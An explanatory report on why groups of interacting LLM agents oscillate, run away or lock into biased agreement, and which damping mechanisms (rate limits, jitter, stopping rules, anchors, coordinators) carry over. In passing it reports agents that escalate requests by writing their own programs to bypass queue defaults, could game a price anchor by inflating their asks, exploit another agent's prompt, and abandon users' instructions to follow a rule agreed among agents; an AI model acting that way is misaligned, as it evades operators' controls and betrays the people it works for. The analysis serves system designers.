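Nearly every group eventually agreed on one word. In small groups the winning word was a matter of chance, but the same word won more often as groups got larger. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending in agreement that settled on "African" rose with group size from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100%, according to the preprint by Flint and colleagues.

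Part of the reason is that random variation averages out in larger groups. Suppose each agent independently starts with a 55% chance of choosing word A. A majority starts with A 69% of the time in a group of 25, 84% in a group of 101 and 99.9% in a group of 1,001. If the early majority wins, a large group will almost always settle on A, even though each agent favors it only slightly.

Some groups of agents developed a bias that single agents didn't have, and others reversed the agents' individual bias. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". An agent's first choice doesn't show how it will react to what others have chosen, so tests of single agents can miss a group's bias.

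Testing a small group isn't always enough either, because the size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama groups never agreed. The groups that did agree locked in on a biased choice, with no oscillation to warn an observer. The study covers only choices between two words in groups that share one model, so mixed groups may behave differently.

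### When correction comes too late

Agents can also agree on something false. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, let six agents share answers over five rounds. Without a defence, the reproduction number of false claims was 1.08, so they were spreading. It fell to 0.81 with a defence that combined fact-checking, less trust in unreliable agents, limits on interaction and isolation of the worst agents. Because these measures were used together, the drop can't be attributed to fact-checking alone.

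Fact-checking takes time, though, and Itkin models what happens if the group has moved on before the correction arrives. An agent's belief is a number, and its error e is the distance from the truth. In the simplest case,

e(t+1) = a·e(t) − β·e(t−δ).

This is the first section's equation for delayed correction with one addition, a. Here a is the share of the error that remains after the agents, some of whom know the truth, listen to each other.

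Suppose a is 1, the delay is two rounds and the error has been 10 for some time. With β = 0.8, the error goes to 2, −6, −14 and −15.6, and later reaches 21.5. With β = 0.4, the error overshoots to about −5, and then the swings die out.

The delay formula in the first section gives a limit on β of 0.618 in this case. Listening to agents who know the truth raises the limit, to 0.78 if a is 0.5. With a delay of only one round, listening to them makes no difference, because the limit is 1 for any a between 0 and 1.

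Itkin tested the idea in three ways. The first was a simulation without LLMs, in which the verifier's response levelled off for large errors. For delays of one, two and three rounds, swings began at 1.017 times the predicted limit. This was the first tested strength above the limit, since the strengths were about 0.033 apart on that scale. The result confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about LLMs.

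In the second test, LLM agents estimated numbers while an ordinary program told them what to answer, correcting by half of either the current error or the error from five rounds earlier. With the five-round delay, the mathematical model predicts growing swings when the correction exceeds 0.285 of the error, as it did here. In five of the six LLMs, estimates varied clearly more with the delay than without it. For Qwen3.6-35B, the variation was 4.8 times as large. The result for the sixth, Mistral-Nemo, wasn't statistically significant, though its estimates overshot the truth in both directions in 58% of runs with the delay and in none without it.

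The agents had instructions to follow the program's suggestions, so the test shows that LLM agents can pass on a swing that a program imposes, but not that ordinary fact-checking causes one. The runs were also about as long as one full swing at the limit, too short to show whether the swings would last.

The third test came closer to real fact-checking. Three agents discussed each of 400 factual questions with four peers that always gave wrong answers. Another copy of the model acted as verifier and saw either the current answers or those from five rounds earlier. It is unclear whether this delay made answers more variable, less variable or neither, mainly because agents often declined to answer and a missing answer is neither true nor false. Depending on how missing answers are counted, the average change in variability lies between −0.21 and 0.21 for one set of questions and between −0.14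 and 0.13 for the other.

Itkin's first version, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), claimed in its summary that experiments confirmed the predicted oscillations and that checking facts against evidence eliminated them. The September revision drops both claims and corrects an error in how the program counted delays. It also gives a counterexample to the argument that swings can't occur when an error can't fall below zero. If something keeps pushing the group towards a falsehood, the error can repeat 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 forever.

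### Two agents, one draft

Besides late correction, hidden beliefs may keep agents from agreeing on the right answer. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) models each agent as having a hidden belief that keeps influencing its answers, and finds that discussions settle within the range of these beliefs.

*Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) analyses what happens when two agents with different targets take turns improving the same answer. Suppose the answer is a number. On its turn, agent W moves the number 30% of the way towards 0, and agent U moves it 10% of the way towards 10. They settle into a cycle in which W lowers the number from 2.70 to 1.89 and U raises it back to 2.70. If both take much smaller steps in the same 3:1 ratio, both values approach 2.5.

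The loop is stable, although the drafts would look like an endless oscillation to someone reading them. Each agent repeats its own number on every turn, and any disturbance shrinks by 37% per round trip. The agents have reached a compromise that misses both targets, and more rounds won't improve it. The three coding agents with incompatible instructions escalated because they changed their methods, whereas W and U always push toward their targets with the same strength.

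When answers are more complicated, each agent has the most influence over the aspects that its own prompt covers best. If one agent's prompt says nothing about an aspect, the other agent determines it. Cosentino and colleagues show that an attacker who knows both prompts can exploit this by writing its own prompt to cancel the other agent's corrections. The attacker then reaches its target exactly, and the other agent stays permanently away from its own. They tested the theory on small trained networks and, in part, on GPT-5 mini, but only on fitting lines to data. It may not apply to disagreements about an essay or a plan.

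### Reviews that never finish

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, describes a common design in which one agent writes something and another checks it. If the writer can't fix what the checker objects to, the two go back and forth without converging. A checker with no clear criteria approves whatever it receives, so the loop converges at once without any real check of the work.

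Agents that share notes can also keep responding to each other without getting closer to an answer. One writes down a finding, another adds a follow-up, and the first responds to that, using more computing time each round. Anthropic distinguishes these reactive loops from duplicated work and simultaneous edits, for which engineers have known fixes such as locking a file. It recommends deciding in advance when the agents must stop, for example after a set time, after several rounds with no new findings, or when a designated agent judges the answer sufficient. When one agent writes and another checks, it suggests limiting the number of attempts, after which a person takes over or the system returns its best attempt with caveats.

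The guide draws on experience and gives no figures for how often such loops occur. A rule to stop when nothing new appears can also fail if it checks only for new wording. In Kong and colleagues' conversations, new words kept appearing for 1,000 rounds while the meaning barely changed, so such a rule would never have ended them.

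## Which damping mechanisms carry over to interacting LLM agents?

Engineers designed most damping mechanisms for agents that follow a known rule. Whether one works on LLM agents depends on which instability it treats and whether LLM agents meet its assumptions.

Damping mechanisms often don't carry over to interacting LLM agents. An engineer can set an ordinary program's gain, the fraction of an error it corrects, but can only ask an LLM agent to correct 10%, and the agent may correct 30% instead. The agent's gain also varies with the wording of the prompt and what it has read so far. Copies of one model tend to react alike, so their corrections add up. An agent pursuing a goal may also try to get around a limit that stands in its way.

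These problems matter less when ordinary software enforces the mechanism, because the mechanism then doesn't rely on the agents' cooperation. In the table, "tested" means that researchers have tried the mechanism on LLM agents, whatever the result. "Plausible" means that software could supply what the mechanism needs, but the main evidence comes from other kinds of agents. "Doubtful" means that the mechanism relies on behaviour that LLM agents may not show.

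| Mechanism | What it treats | What it needs | Verdict for LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the rate or size of actions | Runaway | Enforcement from outside | Tested: spending limits cut costs in the Beer Game |
| Smaller corrections when feedback is late | Oscillation | A gain that someone can set | Plausible if a program applies the corrections |
| Jitter and staggered starts | Synchronization | Random delays that differ between agents | Tested: random waiting worked in one small game |
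| Early random congestion signals | Synchronization | Agents that slow down when refused | Doubtful |
| Anchor to an outside reference | Runaway and oscillation | A sound reference with enough weight | Tested: mixed results |
| Trading-style halt | Runaway | A state in which it is safe to stop | Plausible |
| Stopping rule for a task | Loops that never finish | A good measure of progress | Tested: saved computation, not quality |
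| Unequal update speeds | Oscillation | Someone who sets the speeds | Plausible |
| Diversity of models | Synchronization | Models that really differ | Tested: mixed results |
| Restricted observation | Oscillation, and stable high prices | Agents that can do without the information | Tested: helps or harms, depending on the task |
| Coordinator | Synchronization and conflict | Authority and up-to-date information | Tested: helped with some resources |

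### Limits, jitter and congestion signals

A limit has to apply to the right quantity. If the flooded job queue had given each of ten owners ten slots an hour, however many requests they sent, the agents would have had no reason to escalate, because doubling their requests would have gained nothing. An agent could still try to register as two owners, so whoever runs such a queue has to check identities.

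Jitter works only if the agents' delays differ, and copies of one model may choose the same "random" delay, so it is safer to have software draw the delays. Jitter also changes only when agents act, not what they decide. If 1,000 copies of a model each decide to sell a share, spreading their orders over an hour gives buyers time to arrive, but the copies still try to sell 1,000 shares. Staggered starts can do more, because agents that start later can see what the earlier ones chose and pick something else.

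Random Early Detection worked on the internet because a TCP sender slows down when it loses a packet. In the job queue, the agents' programs kept sending requests even though the system accepted only about one in 20,000, which is a far stronger signal than an occasional random refusal. Software between the agents and the queue could force them to slow down, but that would be a rate limit rather than Random Early Detection.

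### A late regulator can cause the swings

A mechanism that monitors a group and responds to it becomes part of the feedback loop, so its delay matters. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) studied this in a simulation of 240 non-LLM agents. Each agent chose between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour. Radical behaviour brought the highest reward, but an institution punished it with a probability that depended on how active the group had been some steps earlier.

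In a simplified version, a small deviation from the balance point dies out if

b·Δ < π/2,

where Δ is the institution's delay and b is how strongly its response pushes back against each unit of deviation. If b is 0.5 per week, for example, the institution can be at most about three weeks late. A response that rises more sharply around some threshold has a larger b, so it tolerates less delay. Itkin proves that just beyond the limit, the simplified system settles into bounded swings.

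The simulation compared fixed agents that ignored the institution, reactive agents that responded only to its latest signal, and learning agents that used Q-learning. The table gives the share of runs in which more than 40% of agents were radical at some point in the second half.

| Delay (steps) | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
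| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

These runs, which Itkin calls "runaway", were large oscillations. The average share of radical agents in the second half of a run never exceeded 30%.

The paper concludes that learning partly protects a group against delay, based on a comparison with a single reactive rule. Without delay, however, only about 42% of runs with learning agents were stable, compared with every run with reactive agents.

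LLM agents could resemble either kind. The GPT-4 forecasters in the first section became steadier when they reread more of their own earlier answers, whereas the committees in the previous section became steadier with a shorter memory.

The effect of response sharpness is more useful to platform operators. At a delay of 15 steps, the share of runs with large swings rose from 16% with the most gradual response to 64% with the sharpest. An operator who throttles agents based on the last hour's load should therefore tighten the limit gradually instead of cutting everyone off at a threshold. Large swings occurred in 32% of runs with a fixed regulator and 20% with one that learned, but this difference could be due to chance.

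### Mechanisms that change what agents know

An anchor can stop a runaway, but only if the agents give it enough weight. In *Machine Spirits*, bubbles formed even though the agents knew the asset's value.

A program could apply the anchor instead, for example by setting the final price to 80% of the agent's price plus 20% of a cost-based price of $30. An agent that worked this out could get around it by asking for $55 when it wanted to charge $50, since 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50. A price ceiling would be harder to evade.

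Using different models should help prevent what Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. But it doesn't reliably make a group steadier. Mixing models made the committees in the previous section diverge faster, and it didn't stop long conversations from narrowing in meaning.

Restricting what agents see has clearer effects, though whether it helps depends on the task. It lowered prices in the market experiments and improved results in the El Farol bar problem, but it made agents worse at finding options that were good for everyone. A platform can restrict information without the agents' consent, although they may still infer some of it from their own results.

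One organisation can easily run its agents at unequal speeds, because it can set how often its software calls each model. But the theory requires the fast agent to settle on one reply to each strategy of the slow agent, and an LLM agent may give several replies to the same situation.

A coordinator can divide up work and settle conflicts, but relaying messages through it adds delay, which limits how strongly agents can react without becoming unstable. If a direct message arrives one round late and a relayed one arrives two rounds late, relaying lowers the largest stable total gain from 1 to 0.618. Critical details also often get lost after several handoffs, according to Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns.

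One way to avoid this is to let agents talk to each other directly and give the coordinator only the final decision. Anthropic did this with 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

### When should a loop stop?

Developers usually end a loop between a writing agent and a reviewing agent after a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested whether a rule based on the text does better. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote and criticised answers to 60 questions that each required facts from several passages. The main rule stopped the loop when the draft's embedding had barely changed for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds.

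| Rule | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | same | 0.670 |
| Stop when the meaning stops changing | −38% | 0.666 |
| Also check quality in every round | +129% | 0.666 |
| Always three rounds | −53% | 0.671 |
| Keep the first draft | −86% | 0.700 |

The rule saved tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but stopping after three rounds saved more. The first draft scored highest, although its lead over the sixth could be due to chance. Relying on the critic's approval saved no tokens, because the loop still ran to the limit.

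These questions had short answers, so the test may understate the value of revising longer work. Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends, which follows from the limit on rounds, but does not prove that the drafts converge. The change from one draft to the next shrank steadily in only about 5% of cases.

Choosing each question's best-scoring draft with hindsight would have raised quality by 0.115. That probably overstates what a better stopping rule could gain, because the estimate uses the same noisy scores to choose each draft and to measure its quality. If all six drafts were equally good, random variation of about 0.09 in the scores would be enough to produce the whole gain.

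### Five reviewers and a report that is too long

Suppose a report is 100 words over its word limit and five reviewing agents have to fix it. In every round, each reviewer measures the excess in a version from two rounds earlier and removes a fraction g of it from the current version. If the old version was too short, the reviewer adds words instead. None of them allows for the other four, so the excess x follows

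x(t+1) = x(t) − 5g·x(t−2).

At a delay of two rounds, the swings die out only if the total gain, 5g, is below 0.618. Each reviewer must therefore correct less than 12.4% of the excess. To avoid any overshoot, the total gain can be at most 0.148, or just under 3% per reviewer.

| Each reviewer corrects | Total gain | Excess after 3, 6, 9 and 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.125 | 63, 34, 18, 10 |
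| 4% | 0.2 | 40, 4, −4, −2 |
| 10% | 0.5 | −50, −50, 50, 19 |
| 20% | 1.0 | −200, 100, 300, −700 |

A correction of 4% works well here because it brings the report within five words of the limit after six rounds and never overshoots by more than about four words. The safe percentage depends on the number of reviewers. If each reviewer corrects by 4%, the process is stable with 15 reviewers but not with 16.

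In a related model, Itkin proves that if agents also respond to each other two rounds late, the combined strength of that response and the correction has to stay below the same limit, 0.618.

Capping the size of each edit is no substitute for a smaller gain, because a cap can stop the swings from growing without ending them. For example, if the reviewers each correct 20% of the length error but can change at most ten words a round, the report alternates indefinitely between 100 words too long and 100 words too short.

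All of this assumes that the reviewers follow the instruction. If the prompt asks for 4% and they correct 20%, a stopping rule can limit the damage. The system saves every version and records its length. If three rounds in a row produce no version closer to the word limit, it stops and returns the closest one.

With reviewers that correct 20%, the rule stops after round 4 and returns the version from round 1, which happens to be exactly the right length. With reviewers that correct 14%, it returns a version 30 words too long. At 20%, a loop that returned its last version after 12 rounds would produce a report 700 words too short.

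The rule also protects against a runaway. If the reviewers misunderstand the task and each adds 2% of the excess instead of removing it, the report grows to 130 words over the limit in three rounds. The rule then stops the loop and returns the original report.

After stopping, the system could go back to the best version and accept only half of each proposed edit. If the report still swings, it could halve the edits again. Repeated halving finds a safe gain even if nobody knows the reviewers' true gain. It doesn't stop a runaway, so a person should take over after a few failed attempts.

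Stopping at the first round without a change would be risky here. At 10% per reviewer, version 2 is exactly the right length, but the reviewers are still reading older versions and keep cutting. By the time they read version 2 and change nothing, the report is 75 words too short. Versions 4 and 5 then have the same length, so the rule would return one of the worst versions. Waiting for two unchanged rounds in a row avoids the mistake in this example.

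Word counts are easy to measure, and a system can restore an old version of a report. Many other tasks have neither advantage. If only another LLM can judge the quality, noise in its judgments may lead the rule to choose the wrong version. Agents can't take back payments or emails they have sent, so the limits have to apply before they act.

### What researchers have proved

The reviewers' limit depends on a simple equation with a constant gain. Eslami and Yu cover an AI agent that also adapts, switches strategies and changes its own goals while it controls something. They treat stability as a budget. With everything else held fixed, the system settles at some rate, and each extra freedom uses up part of that rate:

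settling rate > adaptation + goal changes + delay + strategy switches + workflow changes.

If each switch can multiply a measure of the deviation by ν, and switches are on average T apart, switching lowers the rate at which the system settles by up to ln(ν)/T. Suppose that rate starts at 0.5 per minute, and adaptation lowers it by 0.1 and delay by 0.15, leaving 0.25. If a switch can double the deviation, switches have to be at least ln(2)/0.25 = 2.8 minutes apart on average. Doubling the delay leaves only 0.1 and raises the minimum to 6.9 minutes.

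Eslami and Yu also show how to enforce a minimum time between switches with hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for switching in each direction. Suppose an agent switches to strategy A when a score rises above 5 and back to B when it falls below −5. If the score can change by at most 2 a minute, switches are at least five minutes apart. In a small simulation without an LLM, switching between two strategies that were each stable alone caused instability when the switches were less than about 1.2 seconds apart. According to the theory, a gap of 1.3 seconds was safe.

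The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a system that exceeds the budget may still be stable. It also requires known bounds on how fast the agent adapts and how much each switch can disturb the system, which the paper acknowledges may be hard to establish for LLMs. For example, an LLM's score for a strategy could jump from 6 to −6 between two readings, and hysteresis wouldn't prevent the switch. The theorem covers only a single agent, and the paper notes that when several agents share the budget, no agent can generally check or enforce it alone.

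*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys a more cautious design, in which the LLM is a slow supervisor that sets goals or limits and a fast conventional controller with proven stability does the rest of the control. In a heating system, for example, the LLM could choose the target temperature while an ordinary thermostat kept the room close to it. If the LLM set the target two degrees too high, the room would be about two degrees too warm, but the temperature wouldn't keep rising.

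The survey generalises this example. If the conventional loop can tolerate disturbances and the LLM's errors are bounded, the system's deviation stays bounded too. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the assumptions have to be justified for each system. They also say that current methods can't reliably bound an LLM's errors, partly because a model can be confident when it is wrong.

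Filtering the LLM's output avoids part of this problem. If software accepts only targets between 18 and 24 degrees, the size of the LLM's error no longer matters much. Du and Chan describe two systems that control drone swarms this way. In both, an LLM proposes routes and conventional software corrects them to prevent collisions. They found that studies of LLMs coordinating many agents almost never prove that the group as a whole is stable.

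A filter wouldn't prove that either. If two LLMs control the heating in neighbouring rooms and each responds to the temperature next door, their targets could keep swinging between 18 and 24 degrees without breaking the rule.

### Who could impose a common rule?

TCP benefited because nearly every sender ran the same cooperative rule. The rule came with the operating system, and few users had reason to change it. An LLM agent can bypass such a default more easily because it can write its own program to send requests, as the agents in the job queue did.

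An organisation that owns all the agents can set their prompts, timing and permissions. Agents with different owners are harder to govern because no owner wants to be the only one whose agent backs off.

A developer could train its model to back off, which would change the behavior of many owners' agents at once. But agents built on other models could take advantage of those that back off. Training every copy to respond in the same way could also make them synchronize, unless software added random delays (jitter).

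Agents sometimes agree on rules themselves, as the programming agents in Anthropic's experiment did when they held a contest. But the losers followed the rule by abandoning their users' instructions, so owners may not want agents to be able to make such agreements.

The owner of the shared resource is usually in the best position to impose a rule. A marketplace can limit how often prices change, and a job queue can divide slots among the agents' owners. Neither rule requires knowing which model an agent uses or how it reasons. But the resource owner's interests may differ from everyone else's. For instance, a marketplace that earns a percentage of each sale may have little reason to stop prices from rising.

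A rule on one platform also can't control a loop that runs through several, as the selling did in the Flash Crash. The US circuit breaker can stop all share trading at once only because the exchanges follow a common rule. Platforms used by LLM agents would need a similar agreement, or a regulator able to require one.
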